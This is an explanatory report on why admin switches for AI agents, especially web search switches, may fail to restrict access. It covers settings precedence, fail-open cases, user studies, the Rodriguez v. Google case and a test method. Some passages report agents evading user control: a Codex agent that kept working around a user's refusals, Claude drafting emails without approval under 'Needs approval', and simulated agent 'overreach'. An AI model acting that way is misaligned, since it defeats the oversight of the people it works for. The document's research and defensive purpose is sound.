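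Some products allow narrower entries. GitHub's firewall lets an administrator permit one folder on a site instead of the whole host, so an agent could download packages for one project but not another. This helps when a site keeps different functions at different addresses, but not when two customers use the same address with different credentials, which is why Anthropic's fix had to check the credentials.

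### Microsoft 365 Copilot

In Microsoft's products, a switch for "agents" may not cover every agent. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) announced that two agents, Researcher and Analyst, would remain available to everyone with a Copilot license even if an administrator had disabled agents. The change was deliberate and began rolling out on December 15, 2025.

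Blocking a single agent could also leave it available in other products. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within a company, lets people create agents that answer questions about its contents. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* describes a control introduced in autumn 2025 that let administrators block these agents in Copilot Chat. At that point, the block didn't apply in SharePoint itself, OneDrive or Teams.

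Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users*, from July 2025, describes a third case, a fault affecting customers in one of its US government cloud services. Copilot Chat still appeared in an older version of Outlook after administrators had blocked the app or removed users' licenses. Microsoft says that Copilot Chat continued to follow the separate policy on web search, so administrators who had also turned off web search still had one working restriction.

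### User reports of ignored switches

Users of smaller products have reported web search switches that failed for some kinds of sessions. You.com, an AI search company, lets people build their own agents. Bala reported in *Newly Created Agents in You.com Use Web Search Even When Disabled* that new agents searched the web even if their creator had turned search off during setup, though older agents followed the setting. Bala later found that the switch had also stopped working for ordinary model chats.

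You.com acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix. Bala then reported that the search switch worked again in model chats but still failed when set during agent creation. Creating the agent with search on and then turning search off did work.

A user of Kagi's assistant reported that it searched the web once with web access off, after answering several questions without searching. One user's account can't establish how often this happened or why. The You.com report is stronger because it gives steps that others could repeat, another user described the same problem, and the company acknowledged it.

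## Defaults, conflicting settings and later changes

A setting can name the right tool in the right product and still restrict nothing. Another setting may have overridden it from the start, or the restriction may have worked for months until the vendor changed a default.

### Unset and empty lists

An administrator who wants an agent to contact no outside sites might leave the list of allowed sites blank. In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, the configuration window shows a blank list as "Not set" if it has no value and as "Allow none" if its value is an empty list. Anthropic said in December 2026 that these two states can have different effects, depending on how the configuration reached the computer.

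In the table, "centrally managed" means the configuration comes from Anthropic's Enterprise Admin Console, a bootstrap server or a managed source such as a device-management profile.

| Request | Allow none | Not set, centrally managed | Not set, local file only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch in Chat or Cowork | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Shell command in a Code session, where the sandbox can run | No hosts | No hosts | Any host the network allows, unless another setting turns on the sandbox |
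| Shell command in a Code session on Windows | Any host the network allows | Any host the network allows | Any host the network allows |
| Page previewed in a Code session | Content from the device only | No limit | No limit |

When an administrator tests "Not set" in Cowork, the app blocks every fetch, but a shell command in a Code session on the same laptop may still reach any site.

The app treats a configuration file as local even if an administrator uses a script to copy it to every laptop. Enrolling the laptop in device management doesn't change that, because the app's own configuration has to come from a managed source. Choosing "Allow none" in the local file turns on the sandbox where it can run, but the laptop's user can edit the file.

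Claude Code has a similar problem with its *locks*, settings that make it accept only the administrator's version of a list. If an administrator locks the list of sites that sandboxed commands can reach but doesn't supply one, the commands can't reach any site. But if the administrator locks the list of allowed MCP servers without supplying one, Claude Code normally loads every server that isn't on a denylist.

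A sample policy in the first edition of *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), published in August, contained two errors. It turned on the MCP lock without a list, so the lock restricted nothing. It also set the permitted plugin marketplaces to "true" instead of a list, which made newer versions of Claude Code block every marketplace, while older versions ignored the setting. Soldani corrected both errors in the November edition.

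### When settings disagree

Claude Code can read the same setting from several levels. In Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the organization's settings rank highest, followed by the command line, the user's private file for a project, the project's shared file and the user's general settings. For most settings with a single value, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets one. If a user's general settings turn off the tips that appear while the agent works but a project's shared file turns them on, the user sees tips in that project.

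Claude Code combines the permission rules from all levels, then checks deny rules first, ask rules second and allow rules last. The first matching rule applies, even if it was set at a lower level or is less specific than a later one.

Suppose the organization, a project and a user have these rules:

```
organization   ask:    WebFetch
project        allow:  WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)
user           deny:   WebFetch
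```

The user then asks the agent to read a page on docs.example.com.

| Rules in force | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | User's deny rule | The agent has no fetch tool |
| Organization and project only | Organization's ask rule | Claude Code asks first, although the project allows this site |
| Project only | Project's allow rule | The page loads without a prompt, once the user has trusted the folder |
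| All three, with the organization's lock on permission rules | Organization's ask rule | Claude Code asks first and ignores the user's deny rule |

In the last row, the administrator has made Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects. This setting is meant to stop people from loosening the policy, but here it brings back a tool that the user had removed. Anthropic advises administrators who use it to move any deny and ask rules they rely on into the organization's settings.

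The prompt can also mislead the user when the ask rule applies. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" saves an allow rule, but the ask rule still takes precedence, so Claude Code asks again next time.

An organization's own policies can also conflict with each other if it delivers them in more than one way. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of the settings in the others. Anthropic's web console ranks above a device-management profile, which ranks above a file.

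For example, a security team might put a file that denies WebFetch on every laptop. Months later, a colleague might use the console to change how long Claude Code keeps session records. The file's rule against WebFetch would then no longer apply in sessions that receive the console's policy, even though nobody had edited the file.

Claude Code shows no warning about the skipped file, but since version 2.1.242, running its /status command lists skipped sources. Administrators can make Claude Code merge the sources instead, which also brings in allow rules from the lower-ranked ones.

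### A disabled fetch tool that comes back

Adding "WebFetch" to Claude Desktop's list of disabled tools does not turn off fetch in sessions that route it through the organization's own MCP server. Anthropic documents this as intended behavior and recommends adding the entry for organizations that use such a server.

An administrator sets up the routing by naming the server tool that will replace the built-in fetch. The "WebFetch" entry stops the agent from fetching pages directly in sessions that don't use the server. These include sessions in older versions of the app, which may ignore the routing, and sessions of users whose policy leaves the server out.

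The same entry therefore means "no web fetch" in one organization and "web fetch only through our server" in another. If an administrator disables fetch and a colleague later adds routing, fetch works again, even though the entry is still in the list.

Removing only the routing doesn't fully undo this, because the agent can still call the server's page-reading tool like any other MCP tool.

### Broken policies

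When a control is missing or broken, it *fails open* if the software permits the action and *fails closed* if the software blocks it. Claude Code can fail either way, depending on what is wrong.

Soldani lists more than 20 cases in the November edition of the handbook, and the table shows eight of them. Anthropic's documentation from the same month confirms all of these except the two about lists of MCP servers, for which the handbook is the only source.

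| Problem with the organization's policy | What Claude Code does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The file isn't valid JSON, the format that settings use | Refuses to start | Closed |
| The operating system denies access to the file, and no other policy exists | Starts without the policy | Open |
| A disk error prevents reading, and no other policy exists | Exits at startup | Closed |
| A lock on permission rules has an invalid value | Treats the lock as on | Closed |
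| The list of denied tools is unreadable | Withholds the allow rules beside it | Partly closed |
| The list of allowed MCP servers is invalid | Admits none that users add | Closed |
| The list of denied MCP servers is invalid | Blocks none | Open |
| The minimum version is invalid | Ignores the requirement | Open |

An administrator who tries to protect a policy file by making it readable only by the computer's administrator account could accidentally disable the policy. Claude Code normally runs under the employee's account, so it can't read the file and starts without the policy. The failure appears in diagnostic commands and, for automated runs, in the error output. A missing comma in the file is easier to notice because it prevents everyone from starting Claude Code.

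According to Harmonic Security's September guide, an unreadable settings file stops sessions from starting. That is true when the file contains invalid JSON, but Anthropic's later documentation lists an exception for when the operating system denies access to the file.

When Claude Code can't read a list of denied tools, it withholds the permissions granted alongside the list but can't enforce the denials. A tool that the list should have removed may still be available, perhaps after a permission prompt. Soldani classifies this case as failing closed, which somewhat overstates the protection.

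Failing open is sometimes reasonable. Claude Code ignores a version requirement it cannot read. If it enforced one, a single typo could stop work across a company. It also ignores an invalid value for the setting that turns off all hooks, because the organization may use its own hooks as security checks.

A valid policy can also contain a misspelled tool name, and a deny rule for a tool that doesn't exist blocks nothing. Anthropic says Claude Code warns about such rules at startup, except when the name contains an underscore or an asterisk. MCP tools have underscores in their names, so a misspelled deny rule for an MCP server's page-reading tool produces no warning.

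The effect of a settings error can depend on the software version. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the sandbox section usually made Claude Code discard almost the whole section. Newer versions check each value separately. A company running both older and newer versions could deploy the same faulty settings file everywhere and have a working sandbox on only some of its laptops.

If a network problem prevents Claude Code from downloading the policy from Anthropic's console at startup, it normally uses its last saved copy. If it has no saved copy, it starts without the console's policy and warns the user. An administrator can make it exit instead, but then nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is unreachable. Anthropic noted in November 2026 that it can also require an organization's settings to load before a session starts.

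### Settings that depend on other settings

Cowork's plugins need skills, which need server-side code execution. In tests described in PromptArmor's June 2026 guide, plugins that the organization installed by default appeared on users' machines without skills but didn't seem to work. An owner could therefore see a plugin marked as installed and wrongly assume that staff could use it.

Dependencies can also make an owner enable more than they want. To give staff plugins in Cowork, the owner has to turn on code execution even if nobody needs it in Chat.

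Turning off one capability can also remove others. Enterprise customers control access through custom roles, and Anthropic documented in December 2026 that turning off Claude Code cloud sessions in these roles also stops members from controlling sessions remotely and from starting fixes in Claude Security, a tool for finding software flaws. Soldani gives another example from Claude Code, where allowing only the organization's hooks disables /goal, a command that keeps the agent working toward a stated goal.

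### Sessions that keep old settings

A new restriction may take time to reach agents that are already working. The delay depends on the product and on where the administrator makes the change.

| Change | When it reaches a running session | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most edits to a Claude Code settings file on the computer | Without a restart | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Most Claude Code policy changes in the web console | At the next hourly check | Anthropic, November 2026 |
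| A custom role on an Enterprise plan | Within 15 minutes, sometimes after a browser refresh | Anthropic, December 2026 |
| A user's web tool setting in Claude Desktop on third-party providers | Possibly not until the session next starts | Anthropic, December 2026 |
| Cowork's network egress settings | Not at all, because Cowork reads them when it creates a session | Harmonic Security, September 2026 |

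If an owner adds a rule against WebFetch in the console at 10:00, some Claude Code sessions may keep fetching pages until about 11:00. A session that can't reach Anthropic's server may keep fetching them for longer under its saved policy.

Some console changes take effect only after a person approves them. If an owner adds a hook, for instance, a developer in an interactive session has to approve it first. An organization that uses hooks to check web requests therefore can't assume the check is active as soon as it saves the policy.

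New sessions can also start before their policy has downloaded. When a developer signs in at startup on a computer with no saved policy, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the download. If the download takes longer, or if the developer was already signed in, Claude Code opens the session while the download continues. An agent could fetch a page during this gap, which Anthropic calls "a brief window".

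The delay in applying changes to Cowork's egress settings may explain why the forum user described earlier found that Cowork opened a newly permitted site only after they started another task. The same delay applies when an owner removes a site, so a long task may keep access to a site that the settings page no longer lists.

### Roles that gain new capabilities

Owners of Enterprise accounts can give a custom role every capability at once instead of choosing from the list. A role set to "All capabilities" automatically gains new capabilities when they launch, including beta features. A role set to "All generally available" also gains new capabilities automatically, but excludes those still in testing.

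Harmonic's guide counted 14 capabilities in an earlier version and 19 in mid-September 2026. Anthropic's page listed 34 on December 3. Some of the new entries split an existing capability into parts, so what an agent can do has grown less than the list has. Even so, an owner who chose "All capabilities" in September approved a much shorter list than the role included by December.

Harmonic recommends "Only selected", which limits a role to capabilities the owner has chosen. But Anthropic has switched on some new entries in existing roles. For example, it added separate entries for cloud sessions and remote control to roles that already included Claude Code, and turned both on. Anthropic says this kept users' access unchanged. If a role shouldn't have the new entries, the owner has to turn them off.

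A second role can also override a restriction, because a member with several custom roles receives every capability that any of them grants. Suppose a company creates a "Contractors" role without web search, but its contractors also belong to an "All staff" group whose role includes it. The contractors can still search the web unless the owner removes search from the "All staff" role, takes them out of that group or turns off search for the whole organization.

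Custom roles don't affect members with a built-in role, such as User or Admin. For members with custom roles, "View effective role" shows each capability and the role that grants it, which is a better check than reading the roles one by one.

### Defaults and settings that vendors change

According to Harmonic Security, Anthropic turned on Claude in Chrome by default for Enterprise customers on September 10, 2026. The extension stayed off in organizations that had already disabled it. It had also been off in organizations whose owners had never changed the setting, but the new default turned it on for them.

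The browser built into Claude Desktop was also turned on by default for Enterprise customers that day, and Harmonic says users received no notice when it was enabled. Harmonic advises owners to check the current state of both browsers. An organization that had recorded browser access as off in an August review could have had two new routes to the web by mid-September.

Vendors also change what an existing setting does. A Claude Code project file could once turn on a mode that skips permission prompts. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored that mode when a project file sets it, but users and administrators can still turn it on. This makes it safer to open a stranger's project, but a team that relied on the old behavior may find an automated task waiting for approval.

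Updates can change network access too. Earlier versions of Claude Desktop on third-party providers automatically allowed some hosts that the agent's commands needed. Administrators now have to add those hosts themselves when they update.

Vendors sometimes remove a control but leave the capability, as Microsoft did with its DeepSeek setting. A rule can also remain after the tool it names is gone. Claude Code, for example, doesn't warn about deny rules for removed tools such as TaskOutput. These rules are harmless unless a new tool does the same job under a different name.

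### What studies of public repositories found

Two 2026 studies of files in public GitHub repositories give some idea of how people configure coding agents. They did not observe agents at work, so they did not measure how often a setting failed.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,171 repositories that contained agent configuration. Of these, 2,660 were assembled setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP servers. The rest were mainly collections of skills. The study found at least one security exposure in 409 of the assembled setups, or 15.4%. Including missing fields and formatting problems raised the figure to 17.9%.

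The most common exposure was an MCP server package with no fixed version, found in 9.8% of setups and 24.5% of those that used MCP servers. Without a fixed version, the computer can install a newer version of the server, which may behave differently, even if the configuration file stays the same. The other two exposures were broad advance approvals, one for running commands and one for tools that skills use.

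These declarations don't establish what an agent could do. For example, Claude Code doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user trusts the folder, and a deny rule at any level overrides them. The researchers found a related error in their own work. They had counted approvals for the file-search command "find" as permission to run any program, but Claude Code doesn't extend those approvals to the command's dangerous forms. Correcting this removed 62 findings that both their scanner and a separate checking script had accepted.

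The 15.4% figure also can't be generalized to all agent setups, because the search was more likely to find repositories that advertise agent tools, and private company configurations may differ. Kapner and colleagues didn't measure how many problems their scanner missed.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked for declared permission limits in 6,145 agent configuration files. Only 31 (0.5%) had them, compared with 33% of the files that control GitHub Actions, a service that automates software builds and tests.

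This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. GitHub Actions has a standard format for permissions, while agent products use several. The agent sample also included files such as CLAUDE.md, which hold guidance rather than permission rules, and an organization's central policy wouldn't normally appear in a public repository. Madatha calls the result indicative because the software that searched for permissions was unreliable, and a few missed files would change the percentage substantially.

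Madatha also found that 58% of the agent files had never changed since they were added. Many were only a few months old, but even after adjusting for age, people revised them less often than GitHub Actions files. Claude Code's handling of invalid policies changed several times between August and November 2026, so a file could become outdated within those months.

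## What people think a switch does, and when a mismatch is a fault

If an agent opens web pages after an administrator has turned off search, whether anyone is at fault depends partly on what the administrator could reasonably expect the switch to do. Three 2026 studies examined how people understand and use agent permissions, but none included a question about what a web search switch covers. The most direct evidence about an "off" switch comes from a lawsuit over Google's activity settings.

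### How software practitioners judge permissions

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. All of them used AI agents, and 107 of the survey respondents answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all. The survey figure is probably too high, because people rated themselves and chose from fixed answers. Interviewees were confident about what they could see, such as changed files, but less sure how an agent decides when to ask permission or what its sub-agents are doing.

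Nearly all respondents (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access. People who judge risk by whether an agent can change something may overlook that a "read-only" fetch tool can leak data.

Few of the findings concern standing settings. Of the respondents, 50.5% set limits before the agent starts, for example through configuration, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

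Most of the other findings concern approval prompts. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee's experience with Codex applies to both prompts and settings. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses a request, which is often useful. But the user may have meant to rule out either only one action, such as opening a password file, or anything that requires the password.

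Turning off web search leaves a similar doubt about whether the administrator meant to refuse one tool or a result.

The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media and relied on self-reports. The participants were practitioners who use agents, so the results may not apply to the administrators who set company policy.

### Rules that people write in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of those actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

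One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
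|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that approved every action. It was also 14.5 points below the AI reviewer group's, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

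The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping any required work. Of the 35 participants, 10 chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what the day would contain, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it didn't set a limit.

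Participants also departed from their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they had judged some of the same actions in short examples. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for an overreach action and was later prompted to approve it. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases.

All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. An administrator's confidence in a settings page is therefore weak evidence that the settings restrict much.

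Yan's simulation had no real consequences, and its design can't show why the group that set its own rules approved more. That group saw prompts only for categories it had set to "ask". Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result.

A setting named for a result, rather than given a label like "web search", can still leave a tool on if a person or software has classified that tool wrongly. The four rules in the experiment were standing settings named for results, and they had no hidden gaps because Yan decided beforehand which actions each rule covered. In a separate test, a language model sorted real tools into categories from their descriptions. A "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in the blocked category.

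### Settings in five commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. It looks for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. None of the systems fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

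They also examined Claude's chat product, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex in May and June 2026. Using new accounts, they gave each agent some access where they could, such as to a Gmail account or a folder. They then requested tasks under each available setting and tried to revoke the access. Their main findings about the commercial products concern standing settings, including those that control when the product shows a prompt.

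In Claude's chat product, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude sometimes created email drafts without asking, even when that permission was set to "Needs approval". The request appeared in the browser's log as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They concluded that an AI reviewer was sometimes approving actions in the user's place. The only way they found to prevent this was to revoke access to the tool entirely.

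The researchers found no way in the app to withdraw a Cowork session's permission to delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session remained in the history and still had it when reopened.

In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission attached. In agent mode, it worked through a remote browser that had no permission settings, so it could open Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. A user who had seen the prompts in chat mode could easily have assumed that they also protected the email account in agent mode.

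Codex was clearer because its AI reviewer had its own setting and was off by default. Once turned on, though, the reviewer applied to every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner argue that frequent prompts can create an "appearance" of control while the product reduces users' actual control. They couldn't inspect the companies' code, and these products change often, so the individual findings may no longer hold. The "Needs approval" finding still matters here because the label indicated that the user would decide, but the product sometimes did something else.

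### Why prompts can't make up for an unclear setting

A search switch that leaves fetch on is probably still a problem, even if the user can refuse when the agent asks to open a page. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but Anthropic's engineers also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

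Yan's experiment gives a better idea of how people treat unwanted requests. Even in the most cautious group, participants approved 40.3% of overreach prompts. If an employee approved unwanted fetches at that rate, and each decision were independent, the chance of approving at least one of three would be:

```
1 - (1 - 0.403)^3 = 0.79
```

One approval is enough to defeat a restriction meant to keep all public web text away from the model.

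The person who answers a permission prompt usually didn't set the policy. An employee who sees a request to open a supplier's website can't tell that the administrator thought web access was off, and might take the prompt as a sign that the company permits it. Some gaps produce no prompt. For example, in Claude Desktop on third-party providers, Code sessions in the default mode can fetch pages without the user's approval.

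Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that the work is going wrong instead of checking each step. Watching this way may catch a bad edit to a file, but when a user notices that the agent has opened a web page, its contents have already reached the model.

Anthropic has responded partly by relying less on permission prompts. Its sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent work freely within fixed limits, which reduced the number of prompts by 84%. These limits protect an organization only if the administrator knows what they cover, so clear settings become more important.

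### What a vendor promises by naming a switch

An administrator who finds that an agent opened web pages with search off might argue that the vendor broke a promise:

1. People turn off a feature to prevent a result. Few administrators care which function the software calls.
2. The vendor chose the switch's name and knows which tools it controls. The administrator often sees only the name.
3. A reasonable administrator who sees that "Web search" is off will believe that the agent can't look things up on the web.
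4. A vendor whose wording leads reasonable customers to rely on a belief should either make the belief true or correct it.

The vendor could reply that it promised only what its documentation describes:

1. "Search" is the name of one activity, and most people know the difference between searching for a page and opening a link.
2. The documentation states what the switch controls, and a company's administrators can be expected to read it.
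3. No single switch could guarantee the result, because a shell or an MCP server might also reach the web. If names were promises about results, almost every switch would break one.

Suppose search is off, an employee pastes a link to a recall notice, and the agent opens it. The vendor's reply is convincing here, because the employee found the page and "search" doesn't ordinarily include opening a link that someone supplies. An administrator who turned search off to keep out all web text read too much into the label.

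Now suppose the employee gives no link, and the agent finds the notice by fetching a search engine's results page. The agent has searched the web in the ordinary sense of the word, so the vendor's point about the meaning of "search" now supports the administrator. That point can justify leaving on a fetch tool that accepts only the user's links, but not one that lets the agent find pages for itself.

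The point about documentation depends on how easily an administrator can discover what the switch doesn't turn off. An administrator who disables search in OpenClaw or in Claude Desktop on third-party providers is likely to notice the separate entry for fetch. A single "Web search" switch with no mention of fetch is harder to defend, because the administrator would have to infer that fetch is still on.

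A vendor's other products also affect what users can reasonably expect. In Claude's chat product, turning off web search also turns off fetch. An administrator who learned this could reasonably expect the same of Anthropic's other products, even where the documentation describes different behavior.

The vendor is right that it can't guarantee the result whatever route the agent takes. But it built the fetch tool and often turns it on by default, so it can at least say whether the switch covers that tool. It is less responsible for a program that the customer installed and the agent runs through the shell.

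The most reasonable position is between the two arguments. Unless the vendor says otherwise next to the switch, customers can expect "off" to disable every built-in tool that does what the switch's name describes. Turning off web search should therefore stop an agent from finding pages on its own, but it need not stop the agent from reading a link the user pasted.

The administrator's third premise is also a claim about what people believe. A vendor could check it by asking some administrators what they expect the switch to do, but none of the three studies included this check.

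### Defects, documented limits and misleading statements

A session log can look the same whether a restriction failed because of a programming error or never applied to the tool. The table separates three kinds of mismatch, which call for different responses.

| Kind of mismatch | What happened | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software defect | The software doesn't do what its developers intended | mcp-server-kubernetes hid restricted tools but still ran them | An update |
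| Documented limit | The software works as intended, and the vendor states what the control leaves out | Kiro's warning that users could circumvent its web tools switch | A second control, or a decision to accept the risk |
| Misleading statement | The software works as intended, but the vendor's words lead reasonable people to expect something else | Google's activity setting, according to a 2025 jury | Clearer wording, or software that matches the existing wording |

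OpenClaw's failure to filter bundled tools was also a defect, because its developers intended the owner's policy to cover them. An administrator who waits for an update to remove a documented limit may never get one, because the vendor doesn't regard the limit as an error.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a mismatch is a misleading label or a software defect. Michael and Roesner's tests establish what the product did, but not whether Anthropic intended an AI reviewer to approve some actions under "Needs approval". If it did, the label was misleading, but if it intended the user to decide every time, the software had a defect.

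A mismatch can also be both a documented limit and a misleading statement, for example if a vendor describes a gap accurately on a technical page but the label on the settings page suggests there is none. Google's defense in court relied on a similar combination of a short label and a longer explanation elsewhere.

### Google's location and activity settings

In August 2018, the Associated Press reported that Google continued to store some users' locations after they had turned off "Location History". Another setting, "Web & App Activity", also saved location data and was on by default. Turning off "Location History" stopped only one of the ways Google saved locations, much as a search switch that leaves fetch on stops only one of the ways an agent can get web content.

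Google agreed in November 2022 to pay $391.5 million to settle an investigation by 40 US states into its location practices. It also agreed to settle a private class action over location data for $62 million, and a divided federal appeals court upheld that settlement in August 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*. Neither settlement establishes how a court would have ruled on the wording of the settings.

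*Rodriguez v. Google*, which began in 2020, reached a jury. It concerned Web & App Activity and a related setting for activity in apps and on sites that use Google services. Many other companies' apps contain Google's analytics software, which sends Google data on how people use the app and respond to advertisements.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the apps still sent the data when a user had turned the setting off. Google checked the setting and, if it was off, stored the data under a device identifier instead of with the user's account. The switch changed how Google stored the data, but the plaintiffs said they expected it to stop Google from collecting the data.

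Google argued that its wording was accurate because the settings page referred to data saved "in your Google Account" and the privacy policy distinguished personal information from other data. Judge Richard Seeborg found the descriptions ambiguous. He wrote that they "nowhere" explained with reasonable clarity that the setting controlled only whether Google separated the data from the account. He left a jury to decide how a reasonable user would understand them.

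In 2019, a Google employee wrote that the company would need to change its description to say that it still logged data when the setting was off. In other internal messages, employees called the wording "intentionally vague". Seeborg noted that a jury could treat these messages as evidence of a deliberate choice or as ordinary suggestions from staff trying to improve a product.

In January 2022, Judge Seeborg dismissed the plaintiffs' attempt to enforce the setting's description as a contract, ruling that a promise not to collect data was not a contract, as JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses breach of contract claims in privacy class action* (2022) reported. Their privacy claims went ahead.

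In September 2025, the jury found Google liable for two privacy violations under California law and awarded $425.7 million. It rejected Google's argument that users had consented, but found that Google had not violated a state law on unauthorized access to computer data, and it awarded no punitive damages. The class had 98 million users and 174 million devices, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026), so the award came to a little over $4 per user. Google said the decision was based on a misunderstanding of how its products work, Fortune (2025) reported.

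The plaintiffs then asked for another $2.36 billion and an order to stop the collection. Seeborg refused both in January 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) states that the violation came from misrepresenting what Google collected, and that collecting the data was not unlawful in itself.

The order also cites a survey that Google commissioned, in which participants expected that turning off the setting would stop Google from saving their activity. The order doesn't give the number of participants or the share who expected this, but the survey concerned a specific switch, which none of the three agent studies did.

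After the trial, Google changed its wording instead of stopping the collection. It now states at the top of the page that it can collect and use data not associated with the user's account, whatever the settings. Seeborg accepted that this fixed the main problem. Under the old wording, users had to infer from a statement about their account that Google might keep data somewhere else.

Similarly, when a page states only that a switch controls web search, an administrator has to notice that fetch isn't mentioned and infer that it stays on. Adding a sentence that says fetch stays on could remove the need to guess.

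The verdict is not yet final. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) reported on September 1 that Seeborg had again refused to set it aside. Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21 but had not yet set out its arguments, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

*Rodriguez* is better evidence of how people read a switch than of whether an AI vendor would be liable for a similar gap. The plaintiffs had to prove that Google's conduct was highly offensive, which would be hard to do if an agent only read a public page for an employee. Google was also collecting data about the people who had turned the setting off, while a fetch tool usually works for the customer. Those people were ordinary users, and a court might expect a company's administrator to read more of the documentation.

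### The US test for a deceptive practice

US deception law applies more directly to a misleading label, because it doesn't require anyone to show that a practice was offensive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people.
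- The people it is likely to mislead are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
- The point is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a vendor meant to deceive anyone. Accurate fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, so the vendor can't always rely on a technical page that few customers read.

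When a search switch leaves the fetch tool on, the third condition is probably the easiest to meet, because an administrator who knew about the tool might disable it, block the network connection or choose another product. The other two conditions depend on the vendor's wording and on the audience.

| What the vendor tells administrators | What fetch can do with search off | How strong a deception claim would be |
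|---|---|---|
| Separate switches for "Web search" and "Web fetch" on the same page | Open any public page | Weak, because the page shows both tools |
| One "Web search" switch, with no mention of fetch | Open only links from the user | Fairly weak, because the agent can't find pages itself |
| One "Web search" switch, with no mention of fetch | Open any public page | Arguable, because the agent can still search in the ordinary sense |
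| "When this is off, the agent can't access the internet" | Open any public page | Strong, because the statement is false |

These rows apply the general test and are not predictions about a particular company. The result in the third row would depend largely on whether typical administrators know that agents have separate search and fetch tools. A vendor that sells to security specialists could more reasonably assume they do than one that sells to small businesses, where the person who manages the settings may have another full-time job.

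## Testing whether a disabled feature is off

If the label doesn't make clear what the switch controls, an administrator can test it. A good test uses a web page on a server the organization owns. The server's log records every request for that page, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

### A test for web access

Suppose the administrator wants no public web content to reach the agent. The test has six steps:

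1. Write down the outcome to prevent, here "text from a public web page reaches the model".
2. List every known route to that outcome, including shell commands, MCP servers, browsers and sub-agents.
3. List the surfaces that staff use and the roles they hold.
4. Try each combination of route, surface and role with a harmless test page.
5. Record whether a request reached the server and whether the page's text came back.
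6. Repeat the tests after updates and changes to settings.

For each attempt, the administrator puts a new page on the server at an address nobody could guess. The page contains only a random code word, which appears in neither the address nor the prompt. In a new session, the administrator gives the agent the address, names the tool to use, and asks for the word.

Reusing a page can spoil the result, because the software may have stored a copy of it or the agent may remember the word. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that Claude's memory has worked across chat and Cowork sessions in the cloud since August 2026.

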